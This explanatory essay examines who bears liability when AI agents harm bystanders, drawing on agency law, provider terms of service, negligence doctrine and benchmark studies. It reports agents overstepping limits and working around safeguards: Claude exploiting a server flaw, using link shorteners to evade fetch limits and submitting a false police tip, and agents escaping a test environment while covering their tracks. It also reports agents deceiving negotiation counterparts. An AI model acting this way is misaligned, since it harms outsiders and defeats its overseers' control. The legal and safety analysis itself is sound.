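Human agents owe loyalty to their principals, but the law also holds them personally liable for wrongs they commit against outsiders, and a client's instructions are generally no defence. If an estate agent lies to a buyer about a rotten roof, the buyer may sue the agent as well as the seller. Nobody can sue a piece of software, so the threat of liability doesn't restrain an AI agent, and whoever writes its rules has to set the limit instead.

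Such limits benefit users too. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, agency law makes the principal manage how much authority an agent appears to have, so that outsiders do not bear the risk of misjudging that authority. If outsiders could not rely on agents, they would stop dealing with them. A hosting company that knows agents will sacrifice its other customers has good reason to ban them from its servers.

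A loyal agent may therefore keep secrets and bargain hard, but it may not deceive outsiders or move a danger from its user onto them, as the caretaker did with the flood water. Someone bargaining with the agent can walk away, but the firm sharing the server can't refuse a danger the agent moves onto it.

Others besides the user also set the agent's rules. *Agents of Chaos* distinguishes the provider, who shapes an agent's behaviour through training and built-in constraints, from the owner, who shapes it through instructions and permissions. A deployer may add its own settings in between, and developers publish rules about whose instructions come first. When instructions conflict, a sensible arrangement is to let users make the agent more considerate of strangers but not less. The shop owner could then tell the agent to close the shop at the first sign of trouble, but could not tell it to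 ignore the neighbours.

### How agents treat people who are not their users

An agent might not follow the rule its deployer chooses. Researchers have tested in several ways how agents behave towards outsiders, and found that some treat outsiders badly while others obey them at the user's expense.

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games, such as the sale of a used car. In one condition, each agent worked from a written description of its user's wishes. In the other, one agent had no description and had to learn its user's wishes by consulting the user, who also had to approve the final deal. Another model played the user.

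Agents earned 13.7% more on average when a user was present, but they also misbehaved towards the other side in 5.5% of runs, compared with 2.6% without a user. They misstated the other side's offers, proposed terms outside the negotiation and invented urgency, for example by threatening to go to other buyers when the game had none. This misbehaviour brought the agents no measurable gain. The rate was still about 4% even when the user sent nothing of substance after the opening, or only a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you".

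Most of the increase came from inaccurate statements, so some of it may be confusion rather than deceit. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase. The models also differed widely. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the rate rose from 3.4% to 12.9%, while for GPT-5.6 Terra it was 1.4% without a user and 0.4% with one. The users were simulated, and the other side in a negotiation has agreed to take part, unlike a bystander. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will treat outsiders better whenever its user is watching.

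Agents can also be too obliging to outsiders. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) added everyday hazards to 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps and tested 16 models on the resulting 3,678 variants. In one kind of variant, someone other than the user asks for a change that only the user should make. For example, the user has chosen a new password for a payment app, and a contact emails to suggest another. Such messages caused the agents to fail 42.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 73.3% of the tasks it had completed without the hazard. Even the stronger models were vulnerable, failing more tasks because of these messages than because of any other hazard.

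Outsiders can exploit any rule that gives weight to strangers' losses if the agent accepts what they tell it. A competitor could write that it will lose $1 million unless the owner's shop closes, and the agent would close the shop. The deployer should therefore base the weights on losses it has estimated in advance or that the system can measure, and should not let a stranger's message change them.

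In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing live agents that had email accounts, chat channels and the power to run commands on their own machines. Some agents complied with people who were not their owners. One agent, in a dispute about keeping something confidential, had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Its owner lost a working mailbox, which may not have protected the information. A rule that makes the user bear the harm should apply only when the agent has good evidence that doing so will spare someone else.

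Adding instructions may not produce the right balance. Li and Shi tested 13 models on tasks in which the agent had to protect its user's interests while talking to someone whose interests differed. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of trials. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their users. Li and Shi tried two ways to improve loyalty, a set of prioritised instructions and a form of training. Each reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that handles phone disputes for its customers. The scoring mainly reflects the user's interests. One type of task does test whether the agent keeps third parties' information confidential, such as the names of other witnesses to an incident, but deceiving the other side is not among the six types of failure.

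*ManagerBench* (2025) has the design closest to the server example. The model must choose between an option that achieves its goal but harms people and a safe option that performs worse. In a control set, the harm falls only on objects. Comparing the two sets helps distinguish a model that picks the safe option to protect people from one that avoids anything described as harmful. A deployer could adapt this design by varying the sizes of the owner's and the stranger's losses and checking whether the agent switches options where its rule requires.

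### Losses that time or money can repair

The car cases involve irreversible injuries and split-second choices. Agents often have more time and more options. An agent that finds a fault may be able to pause the installation, restore the previous version or wait until the owner wakes up. Under the German commission's rules, engineers should likewise design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, and in an emergency the car should bring itself into a safe condition.

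When every option does some harm, the agent should prefer harm that someone can reverse. Closing a shop overnight and publishing a customer list could have the same expected cost in dollars, but the shop can reopen in the morning, while nobody can make the list private again. The car debate offers little guidance on this because its central cases all involve death or serious injury.

Property damage can be serious. Rule 7 of the German commission puts human safety ahead of property, but the commission admitted that damage to a tanker could cause an oil spill and that other damage could bring down a city's power grid. Similarly, the neighbour on the server might be a clinic that keeps its appointments there, so a deployer that knows nothing about the neighbours should not assume that they can lose only money.

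The same financial loss can also cause very different hardship. A loss of $30,000 could close a small firm but barely affect a large one. By contrast, the EU rule for cars counts every death the same, because it forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics. An agent will seldom know a stranger's finances, which is a good reason for a cap, because it limits the worst outcome without requiring that knowledge.

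The surveys also don't show that people would reject an agent that sometimes puts strangers first. Someone who won't buy a car that might kill their child may still be willing to use an agent that might close their shop for a night, especially if insurance covers the loss.

A deployer could combine these points in a rule with three steps:

1. If the agent can avoid the choice by pausing, undoing its last step or asking someone, it does so.
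2. If an option carries a real risk of injuring a bystander, or of causing a bystander a loss that money cannot repair, the agent rejects it unless every other option would do the user harm that is at least as serious.
3. If only money is at stake, the agent counts a bystander's expected loss double and chooses the smaller total. But it rejects any option with at least a 1% chance of costing one bystander more than $10,000, unless the user would lose more than $10,000 otherwise.

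No theory gives the exact numbers. Doubling the bystander's loss reflects the judgement that a careful user is only somewhat more responsible than a stranger.

In the original example, the agent closes the shop, since twice $3,000 is more than $4,000. If closing cost $8,000, doubling alone would favour option B, but the cap would still rule it out. If closing cost $20,000, as it might in the week before Christmas, the cap would no longer apply and the agent would keep the shop running, leaving the neighbour with a 10% chance of losing $30,000. The owner and the deployer can both foresee this, so they should not let the agent install updates that week.

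## Writing and reading the terms under which agents are deployed

A rule that closes the shop to spare the neighbour determines whom the agent harms, but not whether the owner can recover the $4,000 or who pays if a fault spreads anyway and costs the neighbour $30,000. The first place to look for those answers is the paperwork that came with the agent.

Three layers set the terms under which an agent is deployed. The contract divides costs between the provider and its customer. Published conduct rules, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a model should treat people, including people it does not work for. Technical permissions determine what the agent can access and where it must stop for the user's approval, known as a confirmation gate. A provider whose conduct rules protect outsiders can still have a contract that leaves customers to pay when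 the agent harms those outsiders.

### What an individual user accepts

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025, and ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, found that version still posted on 21 October 2026. Anthropic applies these terms to individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including those who use the agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork through those plans.

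The terms define "actions" as steps that the service takes on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. In the American version, the user is responsible for all of them, with no exception for actions that the user neither requested nor could have foreseen. The user also accepts that actions may not "operate as you intended", and agrees not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy. A user who did this would lose much of the benefit of having an agent, as in Herbosch's point about checking every output. The advice also fits poorly with Claude Code, where auto mode is now the default.

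One clause excludes Anthropic's liability for damages as far as the law allows, and caps any remaining liability at the greater of six months' fees and $100. Another requires the user to indemnify Anthropic, which means covering claims, damages and legal costs related to the user's use of the service or the service's actions. The indemnity has no cap, and it applies even if the user did nothing wrong.

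Suppose the shop owner runs Claude Code directly on a plan that costs $20 a month, so Anthropic is both developer and deployer. If a fault spreads and the neighbour wins $30,000 from the owner, the cap limits what the owner can recover from Anthropic to $120. If the neighbour wins the $30,000 from Anthropic instead, Anthropic can ask the owner for all of it, plus its lawyers' fees. If a court enforces both clauses as written, the owner bears at least $29,880 whichever of them the neighbour sues.

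### The same agent on a business plan

A firm that uses Claude Code through a Team or Enterprise plan, or through Anthropic's programming interface, gets a different contract, the *Commercial Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas gives its effective date as 17 June 2025. The table compares it with two versions of Anthropic's consumer terms, one for the United States and one for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

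| | US consumer | EEA and Swiss consumer | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's actions | The user, for all of them | The user, for all of them | The customer, for all activity under its account |
| What the customer must cover for Anthropic | Any claim or loss related to using the service or its actions | No indemnity in the liability section | Outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs and data, or to use that breaks the rules |
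| What Anthropic must cover for the customer | Nothing | Nothing | Outsiders' intellectual property claims over paid use |
| Cap on Anthropic's other liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or €100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees |

The business terms are more even-handed, because each side makes a promise to the other and the cap protects both. But Anthropic's promise covers intellectual property claims, such as a claim that Claude's output copies someone's code, and not a claim that an agent took down a neighbour's server. The owner would also struggle to recover their own $4,000, however large the year's fees, because the terms exclude lost profits, revenue and data, and a closed shop mostly loses sales.

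The customer's promise is harder to interpret. It covers outsiders' claims "related to" the customer's inputs, and an instruction to install updates is an input. Read broadly, the promise would make the customer cover almost any harm an agent does, because every agent starts from some instruction. The clause could also be read as covering only inputs that are themselves the problem, such as stolen data. A drafter could add one sentence to specify which reading applies.

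The rules of use can also shift the cost to the user. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, makes users responsible for making sure the agents they build or deploy comply with it, including when those agents act through browsers and connected systems. Anthropic forbids exploiting a system's weaknesses without the owner's permission, bypassing security controls and getting around other platforms' terms. If a firm's agent broke into a cloud provider's servers, as Alice's did, Anthropic could argue that the firm had broken the policy. The firm would then have to defend Anthropic against the provider's claim, and the twelve-month cap does not apply to indemnities.

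The firm can reasonably reply that it never asked for a break-in and that Anthropic trained the model that carried one out. But the contract does not clearly settle whether this releases the firm. It releases the firm to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, and that list does not include ordinary carelessness.

Customers who try new features early get less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide no indemnity for beta services and cap the company's liability for them at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is less. Since new agent features often appear first as previews, customers have the least protection when nobody knows much about how a feature fails.

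### Other providers, and firms in the middle

Anthropic's competitors have made similar distinctions. In the autumn of 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over what their models generated. Those promises covered content, so they would not help a customer whose agent deleted another firm's files. Google's general terms of May 2024 and OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 required an indemnity only from businesses, whereas Anthropic's American terms require one from individuals as well.

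The Loyal Agents project compared providers' consumer terms, using copies it downloaded in April 2026. It classed the terms of xAI, which makes the Grok models, as allocating risk implicitly through clauses on sole risk, user responsibility and liability caps, and through restrictions on automating high-stakes decisions.

The terms of open-source agents leave the most risk with the user. OpenClaw, a personal agent that anyone can download, comes under the MIT Licence, a short standard text that provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any claim. The licence does not require users to indemnify the authors. Whoever installs the agent is usually both its deployer and its user, and has no company to share a loss with unless a company supplies the model behind the agent.

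Loyal Agents points out that a firm that builds an agent on someone else's model can accept limited duties to its customers even when the model's provider accepts none. Few such firms seem eager to accept duties for what their agents do. In June, the software company Linear (2026) added terms for AI services that protect customers against intellectual property claims, make customers responsible for claims over what they submit, and apply the same liability caps to both sides. They are similar to Anthropic's terms for business customers.

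What a deployer promises to pay for also affects which rule it will want for its agent. If the deployer in the server example covers only the neighbours' losses, option B costs it an average of $150 per installation and option A costs it nothing, so it has a financial reason to close the shop. If it also covers the owner's losses, option A costs it an average of $200 (a 5% chance of a fault times $4,000), and option B becomes cheaper. A deployer that covers both may therefore be tempted to let its agent put strangers at risk, and should choose the agent's rule without regard to its own costs.

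### What a contract can do about a bystander

None of these clauses reduces what the neighbour can claim. A contract can take rights only from people who agree to it, and the neighbour did not agree to these terms. Anthropic's $120 cap limits what the company owes the owner, because it applies to "liability to you". If the law makes the owner, the deployer or the developer liable, the neighbour can sue that party for the full $30,000.

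The contract determines who reimburses whom afterwards. This matters a great deal to the companies, and indirectly to the neighbour, because a party that expects reimbursement has less reason to prevent the harm. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the person who gave it can pay. A shop owner who owes Anthropic $30,000 may go bankrupt and leave Anthropic with the loss. The neighbour faces the same risk if the owner is the only party the law makes liable.

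A contract can also give rights to outsiders. Anthropic's American consumer terms, for example, name the company's suppliers as "intended third party beneficiaries" of the disclaimers and liability caps, so a supplier can rely on a contract it never signed. A deployer could do the same for bystanders by promising to pay anyone whose data or systems its agent damages, up to a stated amount, and letting that person enforce the promise directly. The bystander would then not need to prove that anyone was careless.

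### Limits on unfair consumer terms

Consumer law explains much of the difference between the American and European documents. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar test and bars businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence.

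Anthropic's British terms keep that liability in full. They also make the company responsible for foreseeable losses that result from its negligence or its breach of the terms, though usually only up to the greater of six months' fees and £100. Their liability section has no equivalent of the American indemnity. The cap applies "except as otherwise set out in this Section 10", but section 10 is about who owns the service, and the exceptions are in section 11. This slip might matter in a dispute, because when a consumer term has two possible meanings, British courts must prefer the one that favours the consumer.

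The United States has no general statute of this kind, but its courts can refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed without a real choice. California also does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Anthropic's American clauses apply only as far as the law allows, which makes them hard for a court to strike down. It also means that a user who reads that they must cover all of Anthropic's losses cannot tell from the document how much of that promise a judge would enforce.

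These protections help Alice more than the shop owner, because most of them cover only people acting outside their trade. The British and EEA consumer terms also forbid business use and exclude liability for lost business. A British shop owner who ran the agent on a personal plan would break the contract and could not expect compensation for a night of lost sales.

If a court strikes down a user's promise to indemnify the provider, the loss stays with the provider instead of moving to the user. The bystander gains nothing directly, because their claim is the same as before.

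### What the agent is told about other people

The conduct rules treat outsiders differently. Under the version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude works for its "principals", who are Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and users. It should not take orders from anyone else, but it should still treat them with decency. The standards the constitution takes from professional work include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf, and staying within what Claude has been authorised to do.

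Under the constitution, Claude may also simply report that it cannot find a way to do a task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than subverting a safeguard. It should consider pausing for human confirmation before a potentially destructive step. An agent that followed these rules would not have broken into the cloud provider's servers to get Alice into her class.

The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the user and the assistant should agree on the scope of the assistant's actions, including how much it may spend, which side effects are acceptable and when it must check back with the user. Within that scope, the assistant should minimize harmful or unexpected side effects and tell the user about them.

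Neither document would settle the server case. Anthropic's constitution lists factors for Claude to weigh, such as how likely and severe a harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, how many people it affects and whether they consented. The neighbour's lack of consent and the size of the possible loss count against option B, while the expected costs count in its favour. The constitution doesn't assign weights to these factors, so the deployer has to supply a rule like the one in the previous section.

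The two layers conflict most plainly over an action that nobody asked for. Under the constitution, Claude should not harm an outsider for its user's benefit. Under the American consumer terms, if Claude does so anyway, the user is responsible for the action and must cover Anthropic's losses. A company can defend this combination by saying that the conduct rules state an aim and the contract deals with cases where training falls short of it. But the developer does the training, so when an agent breaks the developer's own rules without any prompting from the user, there is a reason for the developer to bear at least part of the cost.

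A bystander can't enforce the conduct rules either, since they are not promises to anyone in particular. Their main legal use may be as evidence of how the developer thought an agent should behave.

### Where an agent has to stop and ask

Permissions are the only layer that can physically prevent a harm, and they vary between products from the same company. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asked for confirmation before steps with real consequences, such as a purchase. Anthropic's browser extension, first tested the following month, asked before publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. Claude Code at first asked before running most commands that could change something. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that users who click "approve" may not have understood the risk.

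Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) newly requires customers to build their own controls on autonomous physical actions. When Claude steers a vehicle, moves heavy machinery or doses a patient without human approval of each step, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection. A controller that does not depend on the model's output must limit things like speed, force and temperature.

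A qualified person must review a model's high-risk advice or decisions about individuals, such as those on loans, tenancies, jobs or medical treatment, before anyone acts on them. Anthropic exempts certain decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, so a model may approve an insurance claim by itself but not reject one. This protects people who are often not the customer and, unusually for these documents, depends on who would lose from the decision.

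The list leaves out most of what software agents do. Installing an update on a shared server is neither a recommendation about an individual nor a physical action, so the policy does not require anyone to supervise it. Nor does it require anyone to supervise an email to a stranger or the deletion of a database, unless the customer's use falls into one of the listed areas. The general prohibitions still apply, but they forbid outcomes without providing a point at which someone could prevent them.

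### Anthropic as its own customer

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes events that can be compared with all three layers. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

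In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later. They called the delay unacceptable.

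Anthropic had built the model, set the task and run the test, so it was developer, deployer and user at once, with no customer to pass a loss to. If an individual in the United States had run the same test on a Pro plan, the false tip would have been one of the "Actions" for which that person was responsible, and Anthropic could have passed on to them any claim against it over the tip.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had also told Claude in writing never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". If the company that trained the model could leave that gap, ordinary users will leave larger ones. Terms that make users answer for every action require foresight that the developer lacked about its own product. Few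 customers would send an agent to random web pages, and a narrower task would have carried less risk, but companies sell agents on the promise that users can give them broad tasks.

The conduct rules did not prevent these events either. Anthropic described most of them as a form of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This goes against the guidance in the constitution. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

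Anthropic's more immediate remedy was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Bot Mutiny adds that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Without a connection, the model can't do the forbidden thing, as it still could if it were only instructed not to. Customers can rarely cut off web access entirely, since an agent without it is useless for many tasks, but they can block the agent from submitting forms on sites that the task did not name. The link-shortening cases show that such a block has to cover workarounds too.

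The delay exposes another gap. Anthropic's consumer terms oblige users to report unauthorised access to their accounts, but contain no promise that Anthropic will tell outsiders when an agent has affected them. The police found out because Anthropic reviewed its own records and chose to disclose what it found.

### A checklist for drafting or judging the terms

1. Find out which contract applies. The answer can depend on the plan, the country, whether the use is for business and whether the feature is a preview.
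2. Look for a definition of the agent's actions that is separate from the text it produces. Responsibility for those actions should have an exception for steps that the user neither requested nor could reasonably have foreseen.
3. Follow one claim in both directions. Suppose that a stranger wins $30,000 from the user, then suppose that the stranger wins it from the provider, and work out who ends up paying each time.
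4. Compare the cap with the largest plausible loss instead of with the subscription fee, and check whether the excluded types of loss are the ones that the agent is most likely to cause.
5. Check whether the user's indemnity has a limit and whether it covers the provider's own carelessness. A fair one would exclude carelessness and stop at a sum that the user could pay or insure.
6. Read the indemnity together with the usage policy. An agent's unprompted misbehaviour should not count as the customer's breach unless the customer invited it or carelessly allowed it.
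7. Take each promise about outsiders in the conduct rules and find the permission that enforces it. If there is none, treat the promise as an aim.
8. List the actions for which the agent must get approval, and find out what it does when nobody answers. Sending messages, spending money, deleting data and changing shared systems should all be on the list.
9. If a deployer stands between the developer and the user, compare what it promises its customers with what it can recover from the developer. It will have to fund the difference itself.
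10. Check who must tell an affected outsider, how soon, and where that person can make a claim. The terms should also state whether the outsider can enforce any promise of payment without suing for negligence.

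## After a harm: was anyone careless?

Suppose an update went wrong at 3 a.m., the agent kept the owner's shop running, and the fault spread to a neighbouring firm, which lost $30,000. The deployer's terms do not bind the neighbour, so it can sue the owner, the deployer or the developer. Unless a special rule applies, the neighbour must show that the defendant was negligent.

### The steps of a negligence claim

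The neighbour must prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a foreseeable loss. If it succeeds, the court divides the loss among everyone who was at fault, possibly including the neighbour.

Duty is rarely in doubt when carelessness injures people or damages their property. An analysis by the California Legislature restates the state's general rule that everyone is responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The neighbour's claim is harder to win because American and English courts often reject claims for purely financial losses between parties who had no dealings with each other. A firm has a better case if the fault destroyed its files than if it only lost a night's sales, though courts disagree about whether data count as property.

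A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Most disputes about agents will probably be about whether the defendant was careless in this sense, or about causation, meaning whether proper care would have prevented the loss.

Foreseeability depends on how broadly a court describes what happened. Hardly anyone could have foreseen that Alice's agent would break into a cloud provider to open one document. But by the autumn of 2026, every developer could foresee that an agent might hack something. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a Senate hearing on 30 September covered several such attacks. In the best-known one, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks. Anat Lior argues that courts should ask whether such failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts this as a reason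 to recognise a duty, but points out that it does not help divide the fault when the user, deployer and developer could all foresee the same general danger.

### What care means for each party

A user has five main opportunities to be careful or careless:

- Choosing the agent. The user should pick one that suits the task and find out what it tends to get wrong.
- Giving instructions. These should include limits as well as a goal, especially where the agent could affect other people.
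- Granting permissions. The agent should be able to reach only what the task requires.
- Supervising. The user should read what they approve, and should not schedule risky work for hours when nobody can answer.
- Responding to warnings. After a fault or a complaint, the user should restrict the agent or stop it.

How much care a court should demand depends on who the user is. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that users should be more accountable the better they can judge the risks. A doctor who knows a diagnostic tool's error rate can decide when to rely on it, and someone who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings has little ground for complaint. But a passenger in an autonomous car can't assess its software, so it makes no sense to shift responsibility to them from the developer. A hosting company with its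 own engineers should therefore notice dangers that the shop owner could miss.

The deployer and the developer have more to do, because they know more and can change the product:

- The deployer should test the agent under conditions like its customers', match its permissions to the job, and either block steps that could seriously harm outsiders or require approval for them.
- It should also monitor the agent, have a way to stop it, and pass on what it learns about faults.
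- The developer should train the model on adequate data, test it for dangerous behaviour such as hacking, build in safeguards against known risks, and warn deployers about what remains.
- When new failures come to light after release, the developer should correct them and tell the people who rely on the product.

Companies need evidence that they did these things. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, four lawyers (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) advise firms to keep records of authority limits, testing, monitoring, approval gates and the agent's configuration when it acted. Such records can show whether a firm reasonably supervised its agent or left it unmanaged.

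Courts also look at what other companies do. An article in Noema argues that American law makes AI developers liable only if they omit a well-established precaution that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. If a company does the standard safety work and a criminal then gets the model to run a huge scam, the company will probably escape liability, even if its engineers expected the safeguards to fail. But following industry custom does not always protect a company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand held that tugboats should have carried working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs had them. An entire industry could be careless in the same way if it lets agents change shared servers unsupervised.

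### Comparing a precaution with the harm it prevents

Hand is better known for his formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge was ashore, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. When a precaution only reduces the risk, leaving it out is careless if B is less than the expected harm it would prevent.

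Suppose the owner could pay $200 to test each update on a copy of the shop first, which would cut the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%. If the agent always takes option B, a fault costs strangers $3,000 on average:

- Without the test, strangers lose an expected 0.05 × $3,000 = $150 per installation.
- With the test, they lose an expected 0.01 × $3,000 = $30.
- The test costs $200 and saves them $120, so leaving it out is not careless.

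This result can change if the fault is in the update itself, because one test could then protect every customer who installs it. A deployer with 100 such customers would spend $200 once and save the customers' neighbours $12,000. Skipping the test would then be careless of the deployer but not of the owner, which is a better reason to look first to the deployer than its ability to pay.

The neighbour can also choose which precaution to argue about, and in practice their lawyers would look for the cheapest one that anyone failed to take. Spending $20 worth of time isolating the shop's software so that faults could not spread would have saved strangers the full $150. If the owner could have done this, failing to do it was careless, whatever a court thinks of the test.

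Hand's formula can also assess the agent's rule. It gives the same results as the rule that minimises total expected harm. Keeping the shop running is not careless when closing costs $4,000, but it is careless on the quiet night, when closing costs $2,000. The formula also has the same weakness, because it gives the neighbour's losses no extra weight for being imposed by someone else. If those losses counted double, as suggested for the agent's rule, the test that costs $200 would be worth $240, and leaving it out would be careless.

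Few defendants know these probabilities, and American juries are usually told to consider what a reasonable person would do, not to apply an equation. But the formula shows what evidence matters. A developer that records how often its agent causes faults, and what preventing them would cost, creates the figures a court would need. Unfortunately, this gives the developer a reason not to collect them.

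### Emergencies, and choices made in advance

Courts expect less care from people who must act suddenly. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation Co.* (1941), an armed robber running from his victim jumped into a New York taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked hard and leapt out while the cab was still moving. It rolled onto the pavement and slightly injured a mother and her two children, who sued the taxi company. They lost because the court did not expect someone with a gun at his back to show the judgement of someone with time to think.

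The driver in Cordas needed leniency because he was frightened and had only a moment to decide. Fletcher treated the case as one of excuse, meaning that jumping may not have been right, but nobody could fairly have expected the driver to do otherwise. An agent that finds a fault at 3 a.m. also has no time to ask anyone. But the person who chose option B as the agent's rule may have done so months earlier, at a desk, with colleagues to consult, and the deployer would then have no comparable excuse.

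A commercial case from Singapore supports judging a choice as of when a person made it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software completed sales at about 250 times the market rate. According to Solicitors Journal, most of the judges looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the program, rather than when the trades took place. The comparison with an AI agent is loose, because the dispute was about mistakes in contracts and the software followed fixed rules. An agent built on a language model may respond to a fault in a way that nobody considered. Even then, somebody decided to release it without a rule for faults. A deployer that knows one installation in twenty ends in this dilemma can't claim that it was unforeseen.

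The emergency standard can still apply when a human has to react. If the agent wakes the owner and gives them thirty seconds to choose, a poor choice may be excusable. But this leniency does not extend to people whose own carelessness created the emergency, so an owner who had ignored two earlier warnings would get little help from it.

### Proving the cause and dividing the loss

A careless defendant can still escape liability if care would have made no difference. In an ordinary civil case, the neighbour only has to show that care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose the deployer should have run the $200 test, which would have prevented four out of every five faults. There is then an 80% chance that it would have prevented this one, so the neighbour recovers the full $30,000. If the test would have cut the chance of a fault only from 5% to 3%, it would have prevented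 two in five faults, and the neighbour would recover nothing.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a solution from medical malpractice. When a doctor's carelessness deprives a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it. The neighbour would then get 0.8 × $30,000 = $24,000 with the better test and $12,000 with the weaker one. Over many cases, the deployer would pay for roughly the harm its carelessness causes, whereas under the all-or-nothing rule it pays too much in one situation and nothing in the other.

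This still requires somebody to know the probabilities. The neighbour doesn't have the agent's test results and probably couldn't interpret them, which Herbosch considers a serious obstacle for victims of AI. The European Union considered a proposal to let courts presume a causal link once a victim had proved fault and harm, but did not adopt it.

Finally, the court divides the loss. Suppose a jury finds the deployer 60% at fault for not testing, the owner 30% for ignoring a warning, and the neighbour 10% for keeping no backups. The neighbour recovers $18,000 from the deployer and $9,000 from the owner. Some American states let it collect the whole $27,000 from either defendant, who must then claim the other's share. That protects the neighbour if the owner is bankrupt. The contract may override the jury's split between the two defendants. If the owner promised to indemnify the deployer,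 the deployer could demand its $18,000 from the owner as well.

### Four questions for the agent's log

A jury that has to put percentages on a user and a developer needs some way to tell their contributions apart. Yao would start from the agent's interaction log, the timestamped record of what the user asked for, what the agent planned, which tools it used and what anyone approved. The court should classify the particular step that did the harm, rather than the whole incident, by asking four questions:

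1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and the permissions it had received?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected outsiders, without getting approval?

If the agent's step served the user's goal but the user never authorised it, Yao treats the user like the client of an independent contractor. Such a client is generally not responsible for the contractor's methods, whereas an employer, who controls how the work is done, generally is responsible for an employee's. Most users of agents specify only the result, so responsibility for dangerous methods should usually go to the developer or deployer that gave the agent its tools without adequate limits.

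Yao applies the law of "frolic and detour" to cases where the agent replaced the user's goal with another. An employer is liable for accidents a delivery driver causes on a detour, such as a stop for coffee, but not on a frolic, such as taking the van to visit a friend in another city. Likewise, when an agent's harmful step has no recorded connection to anything the user wanted, the user is not responsible, and the developer is liable for a defective design.

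The fourth question identifies steps at which the agent should have asked for confirmation. If the agent was not set up to ask, that counts against whoever designed or configured it. This question does not affect the classification above. The table applies the questions to Yao's two incidents and to Alice's agent.

| | Davos sponsorship | Attack on the maintainer | Alice's fitness class |
|---|---|---|---|
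| Overall goal | A speaking slot, or at least meetings | Find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog | A place in the class |
| Connection to the harmful step | Clear: a sponsor gets access | Weak: an attack on a critic fixes no bugs | Clear: the agent needed her card details |
| Permission | Apparently none for a large payment | To publish posts, but not to attack people | None: she had told it to ask first |
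| High-risk step without approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best comparison | Contractor | Contractor at first, then closer to a frolic | Contractor |

In the Davos case, the agent agreed to the sponsorship to get what Heyneman wanted. Yao would hold the developer or deployer responsible if the agent could make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts or make payments. Because he was the main person who lost money, any such fault would reduce what he recovers. The businessman who negotiated with the agent might want to hold Heyneman to the deal, so Heyneman's fault would matter to him in a different way.

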